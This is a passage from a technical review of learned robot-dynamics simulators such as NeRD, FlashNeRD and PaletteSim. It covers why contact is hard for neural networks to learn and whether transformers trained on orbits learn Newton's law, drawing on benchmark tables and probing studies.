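Xu and colleagues trained NeRD on real measurements for only one system, the tossed cube. The data come from *ContactNets* (2020), in which three cameras running at 148 frames per second recorded a 10 cm acrylic cube thrown onto a wooden surface. A thin layer of gelatinous, low-friction material covered the corners to make the contacts more regular, so the cube is probably easier to predict than a bare one. The dataset has 570 tosses, or about 60,000 steps.

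Xu and colleagues rebuilt the scene in Warp and tuned its contact and inertia settings by hand to match the recordings. They trained a NeRD model on 10,000 simulated tosses, then trained it further on 400 of the real ones. They trained another NeRD model on the real tosses alone. They measured the mean error over 80 steps, a little more than half a second, on 85 tosses kept aside for testing.

| Model | Position error | Orientation error |
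|---|---|---|
| Warp, tuned by hand | 36 mm | 0.383 rad |
| Graph neural network | 32 mm | not measured |
| NeRD, real tosses only | 23 mm | 0.276 rad |
| NeRD, simulated then real tosses | 18 mm | 0.266 rad |
| *ContactNets* | 17 mm | 0.242 rad |

After fine-tuning on real tosses, the pretrained model had half the position error of the hand-tuned simulator. Most of the improvement came from the real data, since the model trained without simulated tosses reached an error of 23 mm. The simulated tosses mainly sped up training, as the pretrained model converged in fewer than five passes through the real data, a tenth as many as the other model needed.

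*ContactNets* was slightly more accurate than either. It learns the friction and the distance between the cube and the ground, and a conventional contact solver then calculates the forces. Training it took 12 hours, while fine-tuning NeRD took less than 10 minutes. Xu and colleagues also argue that methods built for single rigid objects do not extend easily to jointed robots. None of the models was very precise. An error of 18 mm is almost a fifth of the cube's width, and 0.266 radians is about 15 degrees.

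### Which design choices matter

To find out why NeRD works, Xu and colleagues changed one part at a time, retrained the model on the same data, and compared it with the original in two tests. In the first, they simulated a double pendulum swinging freely for 100 steps. In the second, they ran the three policies that had learned to run as Ant in each variant and compared the reward with what the same policies earned in Warp. Those policies had trained inside the original NeRD, so the second test measures how well a variant predicts their reward, not whether a policy could have learned inside it.

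With world coordinates in place of the base frame, the model failed completely on Ant. The robot soon leaves its starting area and reaches positions that do not occur in the training data. Performance on the double pendulum did not drop, because its base stays in one place. The base frame therefore seems to help mainly by making the network's inputs independent of the robot's location, which matters for any robot that travels.

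Another variant received only the state in world coordinates and the torques, with no information about contacts, and had large errors in both tests. Many earlier neural simulators also lacked information about the environment. On the pendulum, world coordinates don't hurt accuracy, so the missing contacts must be the cause. The training data mix many ground positions, so the same state and torque can lead to a free swing in one recording and a sudden stop in another. As with the two carts on different tracks, a network that gets the same input in both cases predicts something in between, which is wrong even when there is no ground. The result on Ant is harder to interpret because world coordinates alone make the model fail there.

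The 26-fold error from predicting the full state instead of the change also comes from the pendulum test. Leaving out input normalisation made the model worse too.

Xu and colleagues also tried three other networks in place of the transformer: a feedforward network (MLP) that received only the current step, and two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM. They found the transformer the most effective overall. On Ant, its predicted reward was much closer to Warp's than that of either recurrent network. Singh found no such advantage in a small comparison on recorded ANYmal motion, perhaps because the dataset was far smaller. Xu's feedforward network differs from the transformer in both design and access to history, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference matters. Giving the transformer a longer history generally helped only slightly.

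### Limits

In most of these experiments, accuracy means agreement with Warp. According to NVlabs' public code repository for *Neural Robot Dynamics (NeRD)*, some of the released models learned from an older version of Warp and may not match the motion in the latest one. A network trained to imitate a simulator also learns its errors, a problem that *PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises for any network that learns contact from a single physics engine. When the researchers simulated one real box toss in four engines with a range of masses, the closest predicted landing point was still 7.0 mm off. Their neural simulator learns from all four engines and can blend their contact behaviour to fit recorded motion. After this fitting, it predicted held-out cube tosses from the same dataset better than NeRD did, and also the recorded walking of a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

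The real-world tests of NeRD itself are limited to 50 reaches with one arm in free space and one set of cube tosses. NVIDIA's *Advancing Robotics Development with Neural Dynamics in Newton* describes a future in which every robot has its own neural model that keeps learning as parts wear and surroundings change. The fine-tuning evidence for this comes from a cube, which has no joints or motors.

Fine-tuning also requires the full state of the robot and the geometry of its surroundings. For the cube, the cameras and a flat surface provided both. A walking robot's sensors usually miss some of this, such as exactly where its feet touch the ground. Xu and colleagues leave fine-tuning on incomplete measurements to future work.

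The training data comes from random motion, which covers a smaller share of a robot's possible states as its degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) increase. ANYmal, the most complex robot in the study, has 18, while humanoids typically have 20 to 50. Xu and colleagues expect that random motion may stop being effective as that number grows. Ataei and colleagues have since trained an optimised NeRD on the G1, and its error averaged 0.32 of the typical spread over 200 steps.

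The speed advantage is small at best. With 512 copies of Ant running in parallel, NeRD computed 46,000 steps per second and Warp 28,000, though Xu and colleagues point out that both could be faster. In the ANYmal training runs of Ataei and colleagues, reaching the same reward took 358 seconds with the original NeRD and 130 seconds with the analytical simulator. Part of NeRD's computing time goes to collision detection, which it keeps from the analytical simulator and which becomes slow for robots and objects with detailed shapes.

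Keeping collision detection doesn't solve every problem with contact either, because NeRD checks for contact only at points chosen in advance. A robot climbing onto a platform may touch the edge with any part of its shin, and if no point lies there, the network gets no information about the contact. NeRD also assumes that the surroundings stay still, so a box that the robot pushes exerts no force back on it.

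## Why is contact hard to learn, and how do recent models handle it?

A foot or a finger moves smoothly until it touches something, and then its velocity changes almost at once. Neural networks fit smooth functions most easily, so their predictions tend to go wrong at contact. NeRD reduces the problem by taking distances to nearby surfaces as input, but it uses distances only at fixed points and assumes that nothing around the robot moves. Several models from 2026 go further.

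### A millimetre of height

Suppose a block is falling towards a hard floor at 3 m/s, and a model has to predict its speed 20 milliseconds later. The block would fall 62 mm in that time if nothing stopped it. If it starts 62.5 mm above the floor, it is still in the air, falling at 3.2 m/s. If it starts at 61.5 mm, it has landed and, assuming it doesn't bounce, stopped. A 1 mm difference in starting height therefore changes the correct prediction by 3.2 m/s.

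If the height measurements are only accurate to about a millimetre, the training data contain nearly identical inputs with two very different outcomes. As with the two carts on different tracks, the network predicts a velocity between the two, such as 1.6 m/s. In a rollout, the next step carries the block 3 cm into the floor.

Real surfaces give a little, and their stiffness is the force with which they push back for each metre of compression. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, describe the simplest case, a point mass at height z above a springy floor:

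z″ = −9.81 when z > 0

z″ = −kz − 2√k z′ − 9.81 when z ≤ 0

Here k is the stiffness per kilogram, and the term with z′ is damping. The stiffer the floor, the more abruptly the force changes at contact. For a mass falling at 3 m/s, the acceleration is −9.81 m/s² half a millimetre above the floor. Half a millimetre below the surface, it is +291 m/s² if k is 2,500, but only +50 m/s² if k is 100.

Corners also make contact hard to learn. If a cube lands on one corner, it tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass lies. Two almost identical throws can therefore end with the cube on different faces, so a model can predict the impact well and still get the final face wrong.

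### The diagnosis in 2021

To measure how much of the difficulty comes from stiffness alone, Parmar and colleagues simulated a 10 cm cube tumbling onto flat ground in MuJoCo and varied only the ground's stiffness, setting it to 100, 300 or 2,500. The cube sank up to 40, 26 and 12 mm into the ground respectively, so even the stiffest setting, which is close to MuJoCo's default, was much softer than a real cube on a real table. They added about a millimetre of error to the measured positions, generated 10,000 throws for each setting, and tuned a separate network for each. A GRU with a history of 16 steps did best in all three cases.

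Some of the error is unavoidable because the measurements are noisy. This part, measured by running MuJoCo itself from the noisy states, was only about half of the network's training error on the hardest ground. The remaining error was nearly ten times larger there than on the softest ground.

More data helped much less when the ground was hard. Going from 50 to 5,000 training throws shrank the gap between training and test error more than 100-fold on the two softer grounds, but less than 10-fold on the hardest. In 50-step rollouts, which cover a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 throws onto the hardest ground did worse than networks trained on 50 throws onto the softest.

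One proposed explanation is that standard training favors the smoothest function that fits the data, while contact requires a sharp jump. The tuning results fit this explanation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes networks smoother, helped on the softer grounds, but the best setting for the hardest ground was zero.

The study is limited as evidence about robots and transformers because it tested feedforward and recurrent networks on an object with no motors. It also gave the networks the cube's position and orientation but not each corner's height, so they had to learn to predict when a corner would touch the ground.

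### Making the jump easier to learn

*ContactNets*, from the same group a year earlier, offers one remedy. The force on a corner jumps at impact, but the distance between the corner and the floor changes smoothly, so the method learns the distance and leaves the jump to a contact solver. In training, it searches for contact forces that would explain each recorded step, then penalises forces that act across a gap or let objects overlap, and friction that points the wrong way. Comparing the solver's predictions with the recorded motion would bring the jump back into training, because a small change in the learned floor height can suddenly switch a contact on or off. Sixty seconds of cube tosses were enough data, but the method needs the object's mass and contact-free motion in advance and assumes that objects don't bounce on impact.

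Graph neural networks, which pass messages between nearby points or surfaces, can also learn the contact response itself. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024), about robots made of rods and cables, cites several such results as evidence against earlier claims that networks could not learn rigid contact. According to *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024), learned simulators of this type can predict the motion of real objects more accurately than a tuned analytical simulator, even with fairly few real trajectories.

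*RigidFormer* (2026) then applied a transformer to colliding objects. It represents each object as a cloud of points, and the inputs for each point include the vector to the nearest point on another object or the floor. An encoder compresses each object into a single token, so attention runs between objects rather than between thousands of surface points. The network then predicts accelerations for only four points on each object. A standard fitting method uses these to find the movement and rotation of the whole object, so the object cannot bend or stretch.

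The main test used MOVi-B, a set of simulated scenes in which objects of varied shapes collide. After 100 frames, *RigidFormer* had an error of 10.8 cm in position and 12.7 degrees in orientation, compared with 17.6 cm and 17.9 degrees for HopNet, a graph network that needs detailed surface meshes. It took 12 milliseconds per step, and HopNet took more than four seconds. When the model advanced ten frames at a time, its error after 100 frames fell to 7.1 cm and 8.7 degrees, because it fed its own output back only a tenth as often. (The comparison flatters the larger step a little, since the model then starts from two true frames that lie ten frames apart.)

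Scenes with many contacts were harder. In simulations of a wrecking ball hitting 64, 125 or 216 cubes, the motion remained stable, but the position error after 50 steps was 1.21, 0.69 and 0.13 metres, respectively. The paper also tested the model on a G1 humanoid by treating its 31 body parts as separate objects. After 100 steps, the errors were 7.2 cm and 16 degrees. This model receives a walking direction instead of joint commands, so it predicts how an already controlled robot moves and can't be used to train a new controller.

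Grasping is also hard because nobody can see exactly where the fingers touch. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) use two networks, neither of which is a transformer. The first predicts whether any fingertip will touch the object at each future step. The second, a diffusion model (which starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction), uses those answers to predict the object's motion. The team chose a yes-or-no signal because measured forces spike and fluctuate, whereas both a simulator and a real touch sensor can supply a reliable contact label.

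Jing and colleagues trained the model on simulated grasps, then fine-tuned it on real grasps by a robot hand with touch sensors. Their accuracy score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the predicted object matches the real one. After fine-tuning, predicting contact first raised the score from 82.5 to 88.2 on a single object and from 75.8 to 79.1 on multiple objects. It made no difference before fine-tuning. In a separate test on the single object, the full model ended within 5 cm of the real position in 73.7 percent of rollouts, compared with 52.6 percent for a model trained only on real data. The researchers acknowledge that long rollouts still drift when contacts change often, and that a yes-or-no contact signal omits the direction of slip and the size of the force.

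### FlashNeRD: one new row per step

NeRD's transformer processes all ten rows of its ten-step window at every step, although nine of them were also in the previous window. Language models avoid this repetition by storing the key and value of each earlier token. They then compute a query, key and value for only the newest token, and compare its query with the stored keys.

A model with a sliding window cannot use this trick directly. In the deeper layers, the vector for row 5 already contains information from rows 1 to 4. When row 1 drops out of the window, a full recalculation would change the vector for row 5, so the stored version no longer matches what the network learned in training. Ataei and colleagues solved this by giving each layer its own short span of rows. In their accuracy tests, the first of FlashNeRD's four layers looks at the current row and the three before it, and each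 of the other layers looks at the current row and the two before it. Together the layers reach back 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 rows, or ten rows including the current one. Because training uses the same spans, the stored keys and values give the same predictions as a full recalculation, apart from rounding.

Each block also runs attention and the feedforward layer in parallel, which saves time because the GPU launches fewer operations in sequence. A direct path from the current row to the output improves accuracy, since the next state depends mostly on the present posture, speed and command.

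In the accuracy comparison, NeRD and FlashNeRD had similar numbers of parameters and the same training data. The errors below are averages over the rollout, in units of each quantity's typical spread, with NeRD's listed first.

| Robot | 1 step | 15 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.00006 / 0.00004 | 0.0005 / 0.0002 | 0.008 / 0.003 | 0.106 / 0.060 |
| Franka arm | 0.0005 / 0.0005 | 0.0056 / 0.0050 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
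| G1 humanoid | 34% lower | 0.085 / 0.067 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.30 |

FlashNeRD was at least as accurate as NeRD in almost every comparison, but on the two more complex robots its advantage after 200 steps was only 5 to 10 percent. An average error of 0.67 on the Franka arm means that neither model could predict 200 steps of random motion with any precision. The larger gain was in speed. With 512,000 simulated robots in parallel, FlashNeRD made 55 times as many predictions per second as NeRD on the cart-pole and about 25 times as many on the other two robots. With 16 robots, it was only about twice as fast.

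These times are for the network alone. Training also involves running the policy, updating it and giving it contact information, so Ataei and colleagues timed complete training runs in which ANYmal learned to follow velocity commands. Each run used 16,384 simulated robots and 300 rounds of PPO.

| Training in | Time to reach target reward | Time for the full run | Final reward in the analytical simulator |
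|---|---|---|---|
| FlashNeRD | 34 s | 79 s | 28.0 |
| Optimised NeRD | 93 s | 205 s | 27.6 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 130 s | 256 s | 27.8 |
| NeRD | 358 s | 658 s | 27.0 |

FlashNeRD reached the target reward 3.8 times as fast as MuJoCo Warp and finished the full run 3.2 times as fast. The policies were about equally good, and the small differences in reward mean little with only one training run per method. The network's time per simulation step fell from 19.6 to 1.3 milliseconds, after which collision checks and the policy took most of the time. The timings exclude generating the data and training the dynamics model, so FlashNeRD probably saves time overall only for people who train many policies for the same robot.

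### Contacts anywhere on the robot

Four fixed contact points on the feet were enough for the walking test. For tasks such as climbing, FlashNeRD has a second version that accepts every contact the collision detector finds, anywhere on the robot.

The number of contacts changes from step to step, and their order is arbitrary, whereas a network needs an input of fixed size. FlashNeRD first describes each contact by the parts that touch, its position and direction, the gap, and the relative speed of the surfaces. The same small network turns each description into a vector e(j). The model then forms a fixed number of summaries, each a weighted average of all the vectors:

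b(m) = Σⱼ w(m,j) e(j), with w(m,j) = exp(a(m)·e(j)) / Σᵣ exp(a(m)·e(r))

The vectors a(m) are learned, so one summary can give the most weight to contacts under the feet and another to contacts with the edge. Each summary is an average, so it doesn't depend on the order of the contacts. But an average can't distinguish one contact from four identical ones, so the network also receives the number of contacts. It uses the summaries at its input and again just before its output, because a contact force acts within the current step and depends little on history.

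To test this version, Ataei and colleagues had a planner steer a simulated ANYmal robot onto six platforms between 15 and 19 cm high. The planner predicted the robot's motion with FlashNeRD, NeRD or MuJoCo Warp, while the robot itself always moved in MuJoCo Warp. The robot climbed all six platforms when the planner used FlashNeRD or MuJoCo Warp, but only one when it used NeRD, which had 20 fixed contact points on the feet and shins. During one climb, the detector found 11 to 40 contacts at each step, while only 3 to 16 of the fixed points were active. Both networks had trained on random joint commands around platforms, without any examples of climbing. FlashNeRD differs from NeRD in its architecture as well as its contacts, so the test does not show how much each contributed, and six platforms are a small sample.

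Planning also takes 1.7 seconds per decision, about 86 times ANYmal's control interval, even on NVIDIA's GB200, a data-centre processor that walking robots don't carry.

An outside test of accuracy was less favourable. Son and colleagues trained FlashNeRD, *RigidFormer* and PaletteSim on simulated data from two humanoid and two quadruped robots moving over rough terrain. Over the first 1.2 seconds, the predicted positions of points on the robot's surface were off by an average of 35.0 cm with FlashNeRD, 39.9 cm with *RigidFormer* and 15.3 cm with PaletteSim. Son and colleagues developed PaletteSim themselves, and their data came from four physics engines, a harder setting than the single engine for which Ataei and colleagues designed FlashNeRD.

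PaletteSim's advantage seems to come from how little its network has to predict. Equations compute how the robot would move if it touched nothing, and the network predicts only how contacts and joint limits shift points on the robot's surface. When Son and colleagues removed the equations and let the network predict everything, the error rose to 34.1 cm, about the same as FlashNeRD's. When they instead replaced their graph network, which passes contact messages only between the closest pairs of points, with a transformer over the whole scene, the error rose to 60.5 cm. This is probably because contact is local, and the transformer has to learn that from data. PaletteSim still uses a small transformer to share information between the parts of a robot's body, where a push on one foot affects all the other parts.

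### Objects that push back

The versions of FlashNeRD described so far share NeRD's limitation that objects do not push back on the robot. For manipulation, Ataei and colleagues divide the work in the opposite way to PaletteSim. The network predicts how the robot would accelerate without contact, and MuJoCo Warp then solves for the contact forces on the robot and the objects together:

M a = M a(free) + Jᵀ f

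Here a(free) combines the network's prediction for the robot with the free fall of the objects, f contains the contact and joint-limit forces, and a is the resulting acceleration. Each contact force acts on both bodies, so when the finger speeds up a cube, the cube slows the finger. The program then uses the corrected state to start the next step.

The task was to turn a cube in a simulated Allegro hand, a robot hand with four fingers, to one target orientation after another for up to ten seconds. The network had learned from 4.19 million random samples of the hand moving without a cube. One policy then trained with the cube's reaction forces, one without them, and one entirely in MuJoCo Warp. All three were tested in MuJoCo Warp for 512 episodes.

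| Policy trained with | Targets per episode | Episodes in which the cube fell |
|---|---|---|
| FlashNeRD and reaction forces | 14.26 | 9.0% |
| FlashNeRD without reaction forces | 1.79 | 18.9% |
| MuJoCo Warp | 14.49 | 8.2% |

The uncertainty ranges for FlashNeRD with reaction forces and MuJoCo Warp overlap, so the two did about equally well. The policy trained without reaction forces, where the cube never pushed back, completed an eighth as many targets. This shows how much the reaction forces matter, but not that a transformer can learn the contact between a finger and a cube, because the analytical solver computed all of it. The solver also has to run at every step, which limits how much time the network can save.

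This version works only for robots with a fixed base, such as an arm or a mounted hand. Every FlashNeRD model works for only one robot, one type of motor control and one time step, and its maximum number of contacts is set in advance. Ataei and colleagues tested FlashNeRD only in simulation and cite the original NeRD's real-robot tests instead.

### Smooth models for planning

The remedies so far help a network reproduce a sharp impact. That suits reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, which need only the rewards the model predicts, but sharp impacts cause problems for planners that use the model's derivatives. In the example of the falling block, lowering the starting height slightly has no effect on the final speed at most heights, but a very large effect within one millimetre. The derivative is therefore either zero, which gives the planner no direction for improvement, or so large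 that the planner overshoots.

Networks also add roughness. Suppose a network's prediction is correct except for a ripple 0.001 high that repeats every 0.002 units of input. The prediction error is negligible, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 3.1. If the true slope is 1, the computed one ranges from −2.1 to 4.1, and the planner may push the wrong way. Over a rollout, the planner multiplies the slopes from successive steps together.

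Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, therefore trade some accuracy at impacts for useful derivatives. Spreading the falling block's change of speed over 4 cm instead of 1 mm reduces the slope from 3,200 to 80, and a planner can then detect that lowering a foot will bring it into contact. Their network is a plain feedforward network, not a transformer.

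The method limits how strongly the network can react to a change in its input. Each layer ℓ can magnify a change by at most a learned factor c(ℓ), and scaling down the layer's weights enforces this limit. The whole network can then magnify a change by at most C, the product of these factors. Training adds a penalty when C exceeds a chosen budget:

loss = prediction error + λ max(1, C/budget)

Asadi and colleagues limited the same quantity to slow the growth of errors in rollouts, but here the main purpose is to give the planner a smoother landscape. A budget of 10,000 worked well for walking. That number is an upper bound, usually far above the network's real sensitivity. Tighter budgets slowed learning, and looser ones gave results like those of an ordinary network.

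The other change concerns the loss. Squared error suits errors that follow a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never occur. When Moore and colleagues examined their quadruped model, most errors were small but a few were huge, as one would expect if the model sometimes misjudges an impact. A Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, fitted them better. For a single quantity with error e and typical error σ, the corresponding loss is proportional to

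log(1 + e²/σ²)

An error of 100σ adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an error of σ under squared error, but only about 13 times as much under the heavy-tailed loss, so a few badly predicted impacts no longer dominate training. The drawback is that training also does less to improve the predictions of those impacts. The heavy-tailed loss lowered the average one-step error from 0.540 to 0.476 for a standard network and from 0.604 to 0.571 for a smooth one.

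The smooth networks predicted worse than the standard ones but controlled the robot much better. The table compares the two in simulation, with the heavy-tailed loss and a planner that uses derivatives. An 11-second trial succeeded if neither the robot's body nor its hips touched the ground. A lower cost means the robot followed its commands more closely.

| Task | Standard network | Smooth network |
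|---|---|---|
| Trot in place | 5/5, cost 2.5 | 5/5, cost 1.9 |
| Trot forward at 1 m/s | 5/5, cost 3.9 | 5/5, cost 3.5 |
| Trot left at 1 m/s | 0/5, cost 256 | 5/5, cost 4.0 |
| Gallop at 1.5 m/s | 0/5, cost 53 | 5/5, cost 15 |

Smoothness determined success on the hard tasks but made little difference on the easy ones. A smooth network trained with squared error also succeeded in all of these trials, which suggests that smoothness accounted for most of the improvement. The heavy-tailed loss helped more when the planner had to rely on estimated states, as a real robot does, reducing the cost of trotting left from 22.5 to 4.1.

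The smooth network also raised the score on the leftward trot from 0/5 to 5/5 with DIAL-MPC, a planner that needs no derivatives, so derivatives are not the whole explanation. DIAL-MPC, which Ataei and colleagues used for climbing, tries out random action sequences. Ripples probably mislead it too, by making some poor sequences look good. Stopping a standard network's training early, before the network became rough, fixed the leftward trot but not the rightward one.

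The planner with derivatives took about 8 milliseconds per decision, within the robot's 20-millisecond control interval. It needed only 16 rollouts because the derivatives already indicate a good direction. The model also predicts the distances between the robot's body and the terrain as part of the state, so the planner doesn't run a collision detector at every step. Predicting these distances is easier on the training terrain, a flat plane tilted at random, than around the edge of a platform.

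Moore and colleagues also ran the planner on a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with the networks frozen after training in simulation. Depending on the costs given to the planner, the robot trotted, galloped, walked on three legs, carried loads and recovered from pushes. It also regained its footing on a slippery slope covered in debris. It fell when stopping from high speed until they changed the weights in the cost. They report no success rates, but the demonstrations show that a learned model can plan through contact on real hardware in real time. They leave open whether limiting sensitivity in the same way would help a transformer, whose attention layers need a different bound.

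## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the laws of motion?

A low prediction error does not show how a network makes its predictions. The network could compute the forces on an object and the motion they cause, or it could recognise the shape of a familiar path and continue it. Both methods can be equally accurate on familiar motion. The difference may matter for a robot controller, which often has to predict the effect of a push or a load that was not in the training data.

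Astronomy has a well-known example of each approach. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that every planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force between any two bodies, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also gives the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, but Kepler's ellipses do not.

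### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict orbits, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law. The training data were 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. For each system, the transformer received 1,000 observations of positions, taken either a week or six months apart.

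Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun). Vafa and colleagues divided this range into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, much as a language model represents words with tokens. They also tried feeding in plain numbers and training on squared error, as most robot models do, but found that bins worked better.

The predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. After 100 steps of a rollout, the squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

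### The inductive bias probe

When a network learns a new task from a few examples, its answers on other inputs depend on which inputs it tends to treat as alike, a tendency called its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, two situations are alike if they have the same state, which for orbits means the same masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

Suppose two cart-pole recordings reach the same position, angle and velocities by different routes. Someone fine-tunes a dynamics model on a few labelled examples to output total energy. A model that generalizes from those examples based on the state will give both recordings nearly the same energy, while one that relies on the shape of the recent path may not.

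The inductive bias probe tests for this in five steps:

1. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state. For the orbits, the answer was a randomly chosen weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. Label 100 examples and fine-tune a copy of the pretrained transformer on them.
3. Repeat this for 100 such tasks, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same held-out inputs, and measure how much their outputs differ between each pair of inputs.
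5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare.

For two inputs x and x′, the quantity in step 4 is the average over tasks D of

(m̂_D(x) − m̂_D(x′))²

where m̂_D is the copy fine-tuned on task D. If the transformer extrapolates by state, a pair with a small difference for the oracle also has a small difference for the transformer, and a plot of one against the other follows the diagonal.

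The transformer's results lay far from the diagonal. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with very similar states. The results were similar when Vafa and colleagues pretrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, or when they tested it on the orbits the labelled examples came from.

A version of the probe run on the board game Othello suggests one reason. Networks trained on sequences of moves almost always chose legal moves, but in new tasks they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Training to predict the next move rewards only distinctions that affect that move. Similarly, a network trained on orbits has to distinguish two cases only if the planets' next positions differ.

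### The force experiments

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet of our solar system, using 1 percent of the true forces as labels. Its force predictions were poor, although it predicted planetary paths accurately.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Searches on five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). An oracle that copied the forces of the two labelled examples with the most similar true states did far better, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer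 relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

The formulas show that the fine-tuned network's outputs did not follow Newton's law. The network need not contain five force laws, though, because a search for a formula to fit poor predictions will return one for every sample.

The oracle also had an easier task, since it received each planet's mass. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, because gravity pulls a heavier planet harder, but the planet is harder to accelerate by the same factor. Two planets whose masses differ a thousandfold can therefore follow almost the same orbit under forces that differ a thousandfold. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points on every test orbit. In their experiment on our solar system, they avoided the problem by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, so the poor predictions there are the stronger evidence.

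### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

The review *From Observation to Insight* (2026) takes the orbital result as evidence that models often fail to learn real mechanisms, not just that researchers have trouble finding them. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues dispute this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), arguing that fine-tuning changes the network's weights and so can erase the knowledge it is supposed to reveal.

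Internò and colleagues repeated the orbital experiment and tracked what changed inside the network. Fine-tuning heavily altered the deeper layers, and the network discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and radius, and relied on constants such as mass. When they instead froze the network and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal values, they recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance. In tests outside the training conditions, such readouts reached correlations above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 in cases where fine-tuning had destroyed the structure.

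Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. When Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, the original networks predicted poorly, but fine-tuned versions still scored well on the physical quantity they were asked to predict.

The two teams' findings are compatible, because a network may contain information about force and still not use it when learning a new task from a few examples. Both findings matter in robotics, where engineers often adapt a pretrained model with a small amount of real data, as Xu and colleagues did with the tossed cube. But their fine-tuning kept the original task of predicting the next state, which probably demands less of what the network has already learned than switching to predicting forces would.

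### Tokens against continuous coordinates

Liu and colleagues trace the failure to design choices made before training, the first of which is binning. Each bin starts with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues found that this map had formed only roughly in the model that Vafa and colleagues released. The best weighted sum of the components of each bin's vector matched the bin's true coordinate with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network without accurate positions can't compute accurate distances, and so can't compute the force.

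Fewer bins give a better map. In a smaller experiment on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. But fewer bins are also coarser. If 128 bins had to cover the range of the solar-system data, each would be 0.78 AU wide, more than the distance from the sun to Venus.

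Binning the positions also obscures the force. With 7,000 bins, each is 0.014 AU wide. The Earth moves about eight bins in a week, and the sun's pull changes that movement by only about one bin from one week to the next. At Jupiter's distance, the change is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. In the weekly sequences, a few recent positions therefore give almost no information about the force on an outer planet, and the network has to use a long stretch of the path.

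A model that takes continuous coordinates does not need to learn a map, but its rollouts stayed stable only when Liu and colleagues added noise to the training histories. With the noise level tuned, the continuous model beat the best binned model at every amount of training data. Without noise, the binned model won when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues preferred binning. Robot models such as NeRD and FlashNeRD take continuous numbers, so the binning problem does not affect them.

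### Two positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates alone did not lead the network to represent forces well. That depended on the context window. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position measured from the sun, and M is the sun's mass. Earlier positions add no information if the last two are exact. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one transformer with a context of two positions and another with a context of 100, both on simulated elliptical orbits. They then fitted weighted sums of each network's internal values to the force and to the shape of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of these fits.

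| Quantity | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse: length, width and orientation | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context grew, the representation of force weakened steadily and the representation of the ellipse improved. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian.

The Keplerian network predicted future positions better, which is a problem for anyone who treats accuracy as a sign of understanding. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to robustness to noise. A network with two positions has to estimate velocity from the difference between them, which magnifies small errors, as it does with the cart-pole's angles. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions averages out such errors. A team that chooses its model by rollout error would therefore choose the network that fits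 a curve to past positions.

Models with equal accuracy can also differ in physical consistency. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares networks that predict a damped pendulum. Two had nearly the same error in the pendulum's angle, but the one built around a learned energy had 5.9 times less error in the energy balance. On a double pendulum, the energy-based version predicted the angles slightly better but the change in energy worse.

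The short context is only a partial remedy. A network that predicts accurately from two positions almost has to compute something equivalent to the force. The method also works only because every orbit in the data of Liu and colleagues had the same central mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the sun, so the same two positions could be followed by different third positions. A network would need at least one more position to determine how sharply the path bends.

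A robot has many hidden quantities, including payload and friction, so shortening the context to make its model more Newtonian would remove the evidence the model needs to infer them.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Much of this evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe takes the vector h of internal values that a frozen network computes for an input and fits a weighted sum to a physical quantity, such as force:

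F̂ = w·h + b

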